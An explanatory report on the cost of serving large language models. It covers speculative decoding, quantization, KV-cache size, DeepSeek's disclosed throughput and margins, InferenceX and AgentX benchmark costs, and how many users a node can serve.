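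**Multi-token prediction.** In speculative decoding, a small model or an extra part of the main model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one step. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, and the checking method gives the text the same statistical distribution as if the main model had written it alone. If each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted, three guesses yield an average of 2.95 tokens per step. Under that assumption, Erdil calculates that, at the same cost per token, Llama 3 70B becomes 66% faster and the 405-billion-parameter Llama becomes twice as fast.

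The gain from speculative decoding comes from arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused while the GPU waits for its memory. Where arithmetic is already the limit, the GPU does the work of four tokens to produce 2.95, and the cost per token rises by more than a third. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) shows that newer models leave less spare capacity. In a batch of well under 43 tokens, DeepSeek V4-Flash mostly routes a guessed token to experts that no other token uses, so the GPU has to read extra weights to check it.

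Attention also limits the benefit of guessing tokens at larger batches. Above 281 operations per byte read, a B200 is limited by computation rather than memory bandwidth. With the compressed attention of DeepSeek's earlier models and a context of 8,192 tokens, normal decode takes 238 operations per byte, but checking even one guess raises that to 469. The best number of guesses therefore depends on how busy the machine is, and is sometimes zero. DeepSeek still benefits from better guessing. According to Umans AI's *Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, DeepSeek's new system, DSpark, delivers V4-Flash's tokens to each user 57% to 78% faster than its previous multi-token prediction, with the same total output from its machines.

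Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the data the GPU has to read. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's efficient point is 83 tokens per second at 70 cents with 16-bit weights, 99 at 37 cents with 8-bit weights, and 122 at 23 cents with 4-bit weights. He finds the largest gains when using fewer bits lets a model fit on a single GPU or node that was too small for it before. DeepSeek V3 is an example, since its 4-bit weights take up 336 GB and fit on one node of H100s.

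The saving depends on the batch size. In the table's example, 4-bit weights would nearly halve the cost for 256 users, from 60 cents to 31. For 8,192 users they would lower it by only 8%, because arithmetic then becomes the limit, and the H100, unlike the B200, has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers. The experts of some newer models, including V4-Flash, are already in a 4-bit format when the developer releases them, so a host can't save any more by converting them.

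**Compressed attention.** With long contexts, reading the KV cache can cost more than everything else. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model whose cache takes up 360 KB per token. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the GPUs read 36 GB for every token they generate, which costs $6.06 per million output tokens. A larger batch doesn't lower this cost. DeepSeek V3 stores a compressed cache of about 60 KB per token, which reduces the cost to about $1 per million output tokens.

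In exchange, the GPU does about four times as much attention arithmetic. Erdil finds that this arithmetic can become the main limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, beyond which a smaller cache no longer speeds up decode. V4-Flash reduces the arithmetic by having each token attend to fewer entries. Some of its layers merge the context into a sequence 128 times shorter, while others select only about 512 entries.

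**Reusing cached prompts** saves arithmetic in prefill but not in decode. Wickham's mix for coding agents has 19 cached input tokens and one new input token for each output token. At the table's costs for 1,024 users, input would make up almost 80% of the total cost if the host had to process all of it anew. With the cache, the total falls by three quarters, and output makes up 85% of what remains. These figures assume that fetching the stored cache is free and that contexts are short, neither of which holds for a real coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* names the main limits in such sessions: how much cache the system can store, how fast it can move the cache between nodes, and whether it sends each request to a machine that already has the right cache.

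### Alderson's estimate of August 2025

Alderson treated memory as the limit for both stages in the calculation that started much of the debate over the benchmark. He assumed 72 H100s at $2 an hour each, or $144 an hour in total, divided into nine groups of eight. He also assumed that each group ran its own copy of DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as V3, for 32 users with 1,000 tokens each. The size of the cluster doesn't affect the resulting cost per token, because twice as many groups would double both the bill and the output.

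At 16 bits, the 37 billion active parameters take up 74 GB. Alderson divided a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second by 74 GB to get 45 passes through the model per second. In prefill, each pass processes 32,000 tokens, so a group would handle 1.44 million input tokens per second. In decode, each pass yields 32 tokens, or 1,440 per second. lennxa quotes the resulting costs as $0.003 per million input tokens and $3.08 per million output tokens, "a thousand-fold difference".

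Alderson's input figure is physically impossible. It requires each H100 to process 180,000 tokens per second, which at 74 billion operations per token is 13,300 trillion operations per second. In *Are OpenAI and Anthropic losing money on inference?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called chillee told Alderson that this was about seven times the chip's peak, and Alderson, writing as martinald, accepted the correction. That comparison uses the 8-bit peak. At the 16-bit precision Alderson assumed, the H100 is half as fast, so the required speed is thirteen times its peak. Once the chip's arithmetic limit is taken into account, input costs about 3 to 6 cents per million tokens, depending on the precision, or ten to twenty times Alderson's figure.

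His figure for output also has errors, but they happen to nearly cancel out. He counted the cost of eight GPUs but the memory bandwidth of only one, which made output look too expensive. He also counted only the active weights, although tokens from 32 users together need most of the experts, which made output look too cheap. The full model at 16 bits would take up 1,342 GB, more than twice the memory of one of his groups. The table above avoids these errors and gives $3.06 for 32 users, close to his $3.08.

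The batch of 32 matters more. Chillee called it arbitrary and said that 256 users would make Alderson's output tokens eight times cheaper. In the table they are only five times cheaper, because a larger batch also needs more of the experts. Another commenter, pama, wrote that large clusters had been producing output for about 20 cents per million tokens since that spring, which is between the table's costs for 256 and 1,024 users. A third, ozgune, argued that Alderson's costs were too low because they assumed GPUs fully loaded day and night, which few companies outside the big labs can manage.

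Chillee still thought Alderson was right to doubt that the labs were losing money on inference, and the corrected costs support this for API prices. Alderson compared his costs with prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, and found margins of 80% to 95%. At the corrected costs of 4.1 cents for input and $3.08 for output, the margins are 99% and 79%. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, they would still be 97% and 59%. All of this depends on Alderson's assumption that a closed model costs as much to serve as DeepSeek R1, and the correction provides no evidence for it.

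Alderson also replied that higher input costs didn't change much for the users he had considered. One of them, on the $200-a-month Claude plan, consumes 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a day. At Alderson's original rates, that user costs about $10 a month. (He gave $16.89, but that is the cost of 50 days of use.) At 4.1 cents per million input tokens, the cost roughly doubles to $22, still far below $200. Whether such plans make money depends much more on how many tokens the heaviest users consume, a number Alderson assumed.

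For a host with 1,024 users, output costs five or six times as much as input, rather than a thousand times as much. This is close to the ratio of five in the list prices of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. His description of input as "essentially free" also doesn't hold for coding agents, because without cached prompts, reading input would account for most of their cost.

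## What throughput have real systems reached?

The most complete public throughput data come from DeepSeek, which released a day's figures from its own service in March 2025. ThePrint's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reported that the company had never published such data before. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's statement. The figures cover all use of the V3 and R1 models through the website, app and API in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time.

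Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion (56.3%) were cache hits, and received 168 billion output tokens at 20 to 22 tokens per second per user. The service ran on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower links between GPUs. It used 278 eight-GPU nodes at the peak but averaged 226.75, because DeepSeek moved machines to research and training at night. A prefill node processed 73,700 input tokens per second, including cache hits, and a decode node produced 14,800 output tokens per second.

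At these rates, the day's input would keep 95.5 nodes busy and its output 131.4, for a total of 226.9, almost exactly the reported 226.75. The rates must therefore be averages over every node in the service, quiet hours included. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the prefill rate as "up to" 9,213 tokens per second per GPU, as if it were a peak, but this is the same average divided by the eight GPUs in a node.

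DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 and worked out what it would have earned if it had billed every token at R1's prices:

cost = 226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

revenue = 342 billion × $0.14 + 266 billion × $0.55 + 168 billion × $2.19 (prices per million) ≈ $562,000

DeepSeek's exact revenue figure is $562,027, which would leave a profit of $474,955, or 545% of the cost and 84.5% of the revenue. Companies normally state gross margins as a share of revenue, so the number to compare with theirs is 84.5%, not the 545% that news reports led with.

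The revenue was theoretical. DeepSeek said it earned much less, without saying how much, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and the API was discounted at night. It needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the $87,072 cost. That cost excludes nodes while they did other work at night. A company with no other use for them would pay for all 278 nodes around the clock, or $106,752 a day, and its theoretical margin would be 81%.

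The cost was 11 cents per million tokens when spread over all 776 billion, or 52 cents per million output tokens when charged entirely to output. If input and output are each charged only for the nodes they use, the cost was 30 cents per million output tokens and 13.8 cents per million new input tokens.

### The reproduction on 96 H100s

Two months later, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, tried to match DeepSeek's results on hardware that anyone could rent. They ran DeepSeek V3 on 12 nodes of eight H100s each, using separate nodes for prefill and decode and spreading the experts across many GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node with prompts of 2,000 tokens. This setup decoded about five times as fast as the simpler method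 of splitting the model across pairs of nodes.

The next table compares these tests with DeepSeek's service and with a test profile, a set of timings that DeepSeek published separately. Prefill rates exclude cache hits, and SGLang's prefill rate is for prompts of 4,096 tokens.

| | DeepSeek's service | DeepSeek's test profile | SGLang | SGLang, simulated multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
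| Prefill, tokens/s per node | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 | – |
| Decode, tokens/s per node | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |
| Context during decode, tokens | 4,989 | 4,096 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Conversations per GPU in decode | – | 128 | 256 | 128 |

SGLang's decode rate was 50% higher than DeepSeek's service achieved, but its contexts were less than half as long and each user got only about 10 tokens per second. The wait for the first token was two to five seconds. The SGLang team also tested prefill and decode separately, using four nodes for prefill and nine for decode. That makes 13 nodes in total, one more than the cluster had. In each test, they assumed that the other stage could always keep up.

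The software could not yet combine multi-token prediction efficiently with the rest of the system, so the last column is partly simulated. The team slowed the attention step artificially and assumed that 70% of guessed tokens would be accepted. It also arranged the experts to balance the load for the test data, which made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decode 2.54 times as fast. A live service would gain less because its users change subject during the day.

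LMSYS puts the cost at 20 cents per million output tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. At $2 per GPU-hour, the decode nodes alone cost that much. Prefill would add 13 cents with DeepSeek's mix of traffic, in which each output token came with about 1.6 tokens of new input. The total would be 33 cents, compared with 52 cents for DeepSeek's service.

In the reproduction, outsiders reached higher rates on similar chips within months, which makes DeepSeek's disclosure easy to believe. The table also allows a rare comparison of theoretical and actual throughput. An H100 running at 70% of its peak arithmetic rate could process 18,900 input tokens per second. DeepSeek's test profile works out at 7,800 per GPU and its live service at 4,000, about half the test rate and a fifth of the theoretical rate.

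Other teams have since run the same model on other chips. vLLM's developers reached 2,200 tokens per second on each H200, compared with SGLang's 2,800 on an H100 with short contexts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per GPU in decode on the rack-scale GB200 NVL72, again with 2,000-token inputs. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that the payments company Ant Group got about 710 per GPU on the weaker H20 with 4,096-token inputs.

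### How InferenceX measures cost

Most current figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on more than a thousand chips. For each model and chip, SemiAnalysis tests many combinations of software, batch size and ways of dividing the model. It keeps the best throughput at each level of interactivity and converts it into a cost using its own figures for hourly ownership cost. The code and logs are open, and *About InferenceX* says that every point on the charts links to the run that produced it.

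The older of its two main tests sends unrelated requests, each with 8,000 input tokens, and asks for 1,000 tokens of output, with no reuse of cached input. The newer one, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions. The paper *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis collected 393 sessions from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced the text but kept the length of each request, the pauses, the shared beginnings of prompts and the points when an agent starts helper agents.

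Agentic requests have far more input than output. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*. In its illustration of a typical session, the last request reads 234,900 tokens from the cache, and the GPUs process only 1,600 new input tokens and generate 390 output tokens.

With so many cache hits, the cost per total token is very low. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, running the model on a B300 costs 0.9 cents per million total tokens in AgentX at 50 tokens per second per user, or 1.6 cents for someone who rents the chip at the retail price of $4.25 an hour. In the V4 runs that Quilici and colleagues describe, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, or about 214 total tokens per output token. At that ratio, 0.9 cents per million total tokens is about $1.90 per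 million output tokens. The true average cost per output token is probably lower, because answer lengths vary more than prompt lengths and a few very long answers lower the ratio of total to output tokens.

With this conversion, Wickham's estimate for Kimi K3 is close to the AgentX result for V4 Pro on a B300. His estimate works out to 286 output tokens per second on each GPU, and the AgentX result to roughly 340. The raw figures differ by a factor of twelve, 6,000 tokens per second against 71,955, because Wickham counts only 21 tokens for each output token, far fewer than AgentX. Kimi K3 is larger than V4 Pro and Wickham's GB300s are slightly different chips, so the match proves little about K3, but his throughput is at least of the right order of magnitude.

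### What DeepSeek V4 Pro costs at different speeds

In the older test, the lowest cost Shan and colleagues found for V4 Pro at 50 tokens per second per user was 15.6 cents per million output tokens. That figure is for a GB300 in June 2026 with multi-token prediction switched on, and it probably leaves out prefill.

The reason to think so is that SemiAnalysis' later *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives 6.5 cents per million total tokens on the same chip at 64 tokens per second. Each output token in this test comes with eight input tokens, so that is equivalent to 59 cents per million output tokens, nearly four times the June figure. The difference in speed can't explain that, because even going from 64 to 111 tokens per second raises the cost by only 65%. SemiAnalysis notes that when prefill and decode run on separate chips, its dashboard may divide the tokens by one group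 of chips and ignore the other. By late May, the GB300 set-up had four to twelve groups of prefill chips for each decode group, so leaving out the prefill chips would make output look much too cheap. SemiAnalysis attaches the same note to its costs per total token, so even 59 cents could be too low.

The correction also affects the electricity estimate of 5.6 cents per million output tokens, which assumes that Shan and colleagues' throughput for the B200 counts only output. At 59 cents, a GB300 produces about 1,100 output tokens per second, not 4,100. If the B200 figure includes input, the B200 is nine times slower than the GB300, instead of 34 times. The smaller gap is not far-fetched, so the B200 figure may include input, in which case electricity would cost closer to 50 cents.

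The table shows how V4 Pro's cost in this test rises with speed. The row for 200 tokens per second comes from a separate list, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, whose figures are unlabeled but continue the same curve. The last column multiplies the GB300's cost by nine.

| Tokens/s per user | GB200, per million total tokens | GB300, per million total tokens | GB300, per million output tokens |
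|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | $0.057 | $0.065 | $0.59 |
| 111 | $0.085 | $0.107 | $0.96 |
| 157 | $0.989 | $0.665 | $5.99 |
| 200 | $5.922 | $2.096 | $18.86 |

Raising speed to about 110 tokens per second per user adds little to the cost. Beyond that, the cost on a GB300 rises sixfold by 157 tokens per second and another threefold by 200. The number of simultaneous requests falls from about 615 at 111 tokens per second to 31 at 157, which leaves few users to share each reading of the weights. At 200 tokens per second, an ordinary eight-GPU B300 server costs $1.41 per million total tokens, less than either rack-scale system.

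In AgentX, costs start to rise steeply at about the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* puts the GB200's cost at 0.8 cents per million total tokens at 100 tokens per second, 2.8 cents at 150 and 17 cents at 200. At 75 tokens per second it is 0.9 cents, slightly more than at 100. A slower service should never have to cost more, so this must reflect gaps in the testing. The best result at 75 came from different software.

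A lab that sells a fast mode has very different costs per token from one that sells the same model at 60 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives an extreme example using GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, conventional software reached at most 181 tokens per second for each user. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode stage into one continuous job, reached 340 on a node of B200s that served a single user. Counting the machines that process its prompts, it handled 160 total tokens (input and output) per second per GPU. At $1.73 per GPU-hour, that is $3 per million total tokens, or $27 per million output tokens. The alternative, a GB300 system, served 12 users at 154 tokens per second each for about $2.70 per million total tokens. Once a host is already paying for very high speed, doubling that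 speed therefore adds little to the cost per token.

### Newer models

By November 2026 SemiAnalysis had agentic results for several newer models at 100 tokens per second per user. *Agentic inference costs* does not state the unit for its costs, but the amounts are so small that they can only be per total token. The table gives the cheapest Nvidia result listed for each model, with the change since an earlier run on the same chip.

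| Model | Total parameters | Chip | Per million total tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | B300, GB300 | $0.001 | −56% since 2 October |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 176 billion | GB300 | $0.004 | −57% since 9 October |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | B200, B300 | $0.007 | −44% and −72% since mid-to-late September |
| GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | 744 billion | B200 | $0.029 | −53% since 2 October |

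The figure of a tenth of a cent for V4.1 Flash is heavily rounded, and the true cost could be 50% higher or lower. Even so, the model costs less to serve than Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which has a third as many parameters, and far less than GLM-5.3, which has only a third more. An estimate of a closed model's cost based on an open-weight model of similar total size could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

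The ranking also depends on speed. At 200 tokens per second on a B300, V4 Pro costs about twelve times as much per total token as Qwen3.5 ($1.41 versus $0.119), although it has less than three times as many active parameters. These figures are for 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

Kimi K3 has been harder to serve quickly. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it does not fit on a single B200 server. In August, none of the B200, B300 and GB200 could give each user 200 tokens per second in the agentic test. In November, the B200 could not reach 100 with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Quilici and colleagues attribute part of K3's difficulties to software. Speculative decoding did not work with the model split across B200 servers until shortly before they wrote, and nobody had tuned the code for older Nvidia chips.

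### Gains from software alone

The largest improvement came on AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Nvidia's B200. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the chip ran it at only one or two tokens per second per user. Much of the model ran on generic fallback code, and the experts were in an 8-bit format because the 4-bit one did not work. AMD's engineers then replaced the fallbacks with code written for the chip and got the 4-bit experts running. By the 26th day, Shan and colleagues measured more than a hundred times the original throughput on the same hardware.

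A hundredfold gain from a nearly unusable start is a poor guide to how much a mature service can still improve. On Nvidia's chips, which ran V4 Pro properly from the first day, the gains were smaller but still large. The B300 became three times as fast in under a week, and the B200 became about 1.7 times as fast in six weeks. The November table shows costs on Nvidia chips falling by roughly half in one or two months. SemiAnalysis uses hourly costs from its July survey, so cheaper hardware doesn't explain the falls. Progress is also uneven. GLM-5's cost on the MI355X rose by 7% over the same period.

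Many of the agentic gains come from reducing work outside the model's arithmetic. SGLang was preparing a new version of one piece of code for nearly every conversation length, and output rose by 27% when its developers stopped this. Another program, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, was converting the entire conversation into tokens again at each turn. Converting only the new part, with a small overlap, cut the average processing time from 185 milliseconds to 11.

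Some throughput gains make users wait longer, which the cost per token doesn't show. For V4 Pro, SGLang's developers added a setting that forces the machine to continue current answers before it reads more prompts. Output rose by 141%, which would lower the cost per output token by nearly 60%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59. Quilici and colleagues put the limit for a live service at 5 to 10 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests, so both waits would have been too long for live use.

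Software that runs fast can still produce wrong output. For over a week, TensorRT-LLM produced corrupted text when running V4 Pro, without an error message, because someone had removed a check instead of fixing the fault it detected. A bug in SGLang put cached prompts in the wrong place, and a model found only 2 of 128 facts in a long text. After the developers fixed the bug, it found all 128. SemiAnalysis says it validates accuracy for every result it publishes. A host that copies a fast configuration from elsewhere has to check accuracy too.

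New hardware adds to these gains. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* that early samples of Nvidia's next rack-scale system ran DeepSeek R1 at five times the performance per dollar of the GB200. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 35 times lower cost than the GB300 on V4 Pro in the agentic test. An "up to" figure is taken at the speed where the comparison is most favourable. At speeds where the GB300's cost rises steeply, a modestly faster system can look many times cheaper.

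An estimate of serving costs should therefore state the date of its speed measurement as well as the speed. An estimate based on software from two months earlier can easily be double the actual cost. A closed lab's software may also be better or worse than the publicly available programs.

### What the tests leave out

InferenceX keeps its machines loaded throughout. AgentX holds the number of open sessions constant and caps fully idle pauses at ten seconds. A real service has fewer users at night but still needs enough machines for its busiest hour. DeepSeek could give idle nodes to its researchers, but a small host usually has no other use for them.

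Requests also vary more in length than any fixed test allows. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production workload whose inputs range from almost nothing to 64,000 tokens and average 13,000. The longest requests Huawei accepts can take up to 30 minutes to process, so it sets aside separate machines for them so they don't delay others. Those machines cost the same whether or not such a request arrives. The AgentX sessions do vary in length, but they come from the staff of one research firm doing one kind of work.

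A valid AgentX run lasts at least 15 minutes and normally 30, which is too short to show how often GPUs fail over a year. The cost per token excludes spare nodes to replace failed ones and the engineering time needed to make the software fast. Shan and colleagues mention thousands of engineering hours spent tuning V4. At $78 an hour, the rate Casoria and colleagues use for a security analyst, a thousand hours cost $78,000, almost two-thirds of what a hyperscaler pays to own a B200 node for a year. Most of that work is now public and free to copy, but a host with an unusual model or chip has to pay for its own tuning.

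DeepSeek's figures give a rough estimate of how much the uneven load raises costs. At the rates in its test profile, its traffic would have cost 35 cents per million output tokens. The service cost 52 cents, 1.5 times as much. If DeepSeek had paid for its peak number of nodes all day, it would have cost 1.8 times the 35-cent figure. Slightly longer contexts explain some of the gap, and one company's figures for one day may not be typical. The same increase would raise V4 Pro's cost on the GB300 from 59 cents to between 86 cents and $1.06 per million output tokens.

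## How many users can one node serve?

Someone considering buying a node usually knows how many people will use it, but not how many tokens per second they will need. "Users" can mean the requests in progress at one moment, the people who send a request within an hour, or everyone with an account. Only requests in progress keep the GPUs busy, and a service can have hundreds of accounts for each one.

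*AI-VERDE* (2025) reports that 78 people made about 97,700 requests to a university service in six months, or roughly seven a day each. The average answer was 359 tokens long, which takes 17 seconds to write at 21 tokens per second, about the speed of DeepSeek's service in 2025. At that speed, the 78 people together would have had an average of about 0.1 requests in progress at any time, day or night.

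That average comes from Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

requests in progress = requests arriving per second × seconds each request takes

If two requests arrive every second and each takes 24 seconds, 48 are in progress at any moment, because that is how many arrived in the last 24 seconds. The law holds for long-run averages even if requests arrive irregularly, as long as the host keeps up. The university service received 0.0062 requests per second, so at 17 seconds per request, an average of 0.1 requests were in progress.

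### How many answers a node can write at once

DeepSeek's decode nodes each averaged 14,800 output tokens per second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each node was generating about 700 answers at once.

Other nodes have to process the prompts. By DeepSeek's figures, the day's traffic needed 131 nodes for decode and 95 for prefill, so the whole service had about 400 answers in progress per node.

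Both numbers describe a node working as part of a group. At 8-bit precision, DeepSeek V3 is slightly too large for the memory of one node. DeepSeek spreads each copy of the model used for decoding over 18 nodes, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At 700 per node, such a group writes about 12,700 answers at once. A company with a single node has to pick a smaller model or store V3 in fewer bits, and it loses the gain from spreading the experts over many GPUs.

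The count also falls quickly if users want more speed. At 42 tokens per second per user, a node could write only half as many answers at once even if its total throughput stayed the same, and that throughput would fall too.

### How many conversations fit in memory

The GPUs also have to hold the KV cache of every conversation in progress. For ordinary attention, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives its size as

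bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts both keys and values, and the key-value heads are the parallel parts of a layer, each storing its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes, so it needs 327,680 bytes per token.

DeepSeek V3's compressed cache is much smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 70,272 bytes per token, somewhat more than the 60 KB Erdil uses.

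Suppose each 80 GB GPU has 50 GB left after its share of the weights and some working space. That gives a node 400 GB for KV cache. The table shows how many conversations would fit, using the cache sizes from Zhao and colleagues. It assumes 400 GB for every model to make them comparable, although their weights would actually leave different amounts of space.

| Model | KV cache per token | 5,000-token conversations | 100,000-token coding sessions |
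|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 KB | 1,138 | 56 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 244 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 155 | 7 |

A coding session of 100,000 tokens is about twenty times as long as the average DeepSeek chat conversation, so a node's memory can hold about a twentieth as many. DeepSeek's 700 conversations averaged 4,989 tokens of context and took up about 245 GB of the 400 GB, so memory didn't limit their number. With coding sessions, memory would be full at 56.

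The node would also generate much less text when serving those 56 sessions. At each decode step, the GPUs would have to read the full 400 GB of cache, which takes about 20 milliseconds at the memory speed Erdil assumes for an H100. The node could therefore run at most 50 steps per second, or 2,800 tokens per second, a fifth of what DeepSeek's decode nodes averaged.

A host can accept more sessions than fit in GPU memory by moving the caches of idle ones to the server's ordinary memory. Coding agents often pause between requests to run tools. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, the median pause was 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth lasted over a minute, probably because the agent was waiting for a person. They report that one program for AMD chips restores the cache of a 32,000-token prompt in 0.32 seconds, whereas recomputing it takes 2.5 seconds.

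### From requests to people

Take someone who asks 20 short questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens. At 21 tokens per second each answer takes 24 seconds, so this person has a request in progress for eight minutes a day. (The people in *AI-VERDE* asked fewer questions and got shorter answers, so for a university this is probably on the high side.)

The host has to plan for the busiest hour. If a fifth of the day's questions come in that hour, each person has a request in progress for 96 of its 3,600 seconds, or 2.7% of the time.

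A host also has to leave room for random variation in demand. When people send requests independently, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. A host with room for 400 requests can plan for an average of about 340 and still have enough room 99.9% of the time. A host with room for ten can plan for an average of only 3.5, and has to pay for the empty places. This is one reason large services make better use of their hardware than small ones.

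One node's share of DeepSeek's service averages 340 requests in progress. Each person accounts for 0.027 of a request, so one node could serve about 12,700 people a day.

If each developer has a coding agent running for half the working day, perhaps three-quarters of them will have one running in the busiest hour. A decode node holds 56 sessions of 100,000 tokens each. If prefill needs the same proportion of extra nodes as in DeepSeek's traffic, the average across all nodes is 32 sessions. One node can therefore serve about 43 developers (32 ÷ 0.75), or slightly fewer if the host never wants to turn anyone away.

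So a node could serve about 300 times as many chat users as developers. Long contexts cut the number of places by a factor of 12.5, but the time each person occupies a place matters more. In the busiest hour, that time is 28 times as long for a developer as for a chat user. It is also the least certain figure in the calculation. If agents ran for only one hour of the working day, with the same peak, the node could serve 170 developers. If each developer ran three agents at once for half the day, it could serve 14.

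### Concurrency on 2026 hardware

The next table gives measured results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, converted to eight GPUs to match one node. The chat results are from SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request.

Two of the agent results come from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis that measures the maximum number of coding agents a system can serve at a set speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives the lowest speed target as 20 tokens per second, while NVIDIA, which published the results per GPU, gives it as 30. Three-quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must receive their first token within ten seconds.

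The other agent results come from AgentX, SemiAnalysis' replay of coding sessions. The figures for full memory are from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

| Test | Hardware | Tokens/s per user | Requests or agents per eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60 GB300s | 26 | 410 |
| Chat | 16 GB200s | 22 | 512 |
| AA-AgentPerf, inputs averaging 27,000 tokens | GB300 rack | 20 or 30 | 460 |
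| AA-AgentPerf | H200 | 20 or 30 | 11 |
| AgentX, about 112,000 tokens per session | 8 B300s, memory full | – | 384 |
| AgentX | 8 B200s, memory full | – | 196 |

Little's law shows that the chat figures include many users still waiting for an answer to begin. The 60 GB300s processed 6,812 tokens per second each, counting input and output, which is enough to finish 44 requests per second in total. With 3,072 requests in progress, the average request must have spent 69 seconds in the system. Writing 1,024 tokens at 26 per second takes 40 seconds, so the average user waited about half a minute for the answer to begin. By the same calculation, the wait on the 16 GB200s was 50 seconds.

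Both systems handled about 240 requests at once per eight GPUs, counting only those whose answers were being written. This is fewer than the 400 in DeepSeek's 2025 service, even though the chips are newer. V4 Pro is a larger model, and this test has eight tokens of new input for every token of output, compared with 1.6 in DeepSeek's traffic. The higher share of input means prefill takes up more of the hardware.

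Another GB200 configuration had 4,096 requests in progress on 24 chips, but the requests waited well over two minutes for their first token, so most of them were in a queue. The number of users a machine serves therefore means little without the waiting time.

**Memory and the agent results.** A B300 has only 50% more memory than a B200, but a B300 node holds about twice as much KV cache, 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This is because the weights take up the same amount of space on both nodes. V4 Pro's files are 832 GiB, or about 890 GB, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. If a B200 has 192 GB of memory, like the GB200, and a B300 has 288 GB, the weights leave about 640 GB free on eight B200s and 1,410 GB on eight B300s.

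This also helps to explain the H200's low figure. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, and only about 240 GB is left after loading the weights. The comparison with the GB300 is still somewhat unfair, because Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, while NVIDIA submitted a tuned configuration for the GB300.

The B300 result also shows that V3's cache size doesn't apply to V4. At 70 KB per token, 43 million tokens would need 3,000 GB, more than the node's entire memory. To fit in the free 1,410 GB, V4 Pro's cache can take up at most 33 KB per token. LMSYS (2026) describes the new cache as three pools of different kinds, plus two for compression in progress, so its size no longer follows from one simple formula. The larger memory and smaller cache explain why the B300s could hold 384 long sessions when the earlier calculation allowed only 56.

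With 384 sessions, the B300s found 91% of the input they looked up in their own memory. With only 196 sessions, the B200s found 73% in theirs and nearly 20% more in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower.

These agent loads are upper limits, and a host that promises fast answers can accept far fewer agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* puts the B200 at about 14 sessions at 72 tokens per second, 8 at 109 and 4 at 147. It doesn't state the number of GPUs, but the weights need at least five B200s, so each figure is probably for one eight-GPU server. If so, at 72 tokens per second the server handles a fourteenth of the sessions that would fill its memory.

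NVIDIA found similarly low numbers for small installations of V4 Pro. With a median input of 64,000 tokens, installations of 8 or 16 GPUs (H200s or GB200s) could serve only 4 to 10 requests at once while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second. The same installations hold about 3.1 million tokens of cache, enough for 48 such requests, so speed was the limit.

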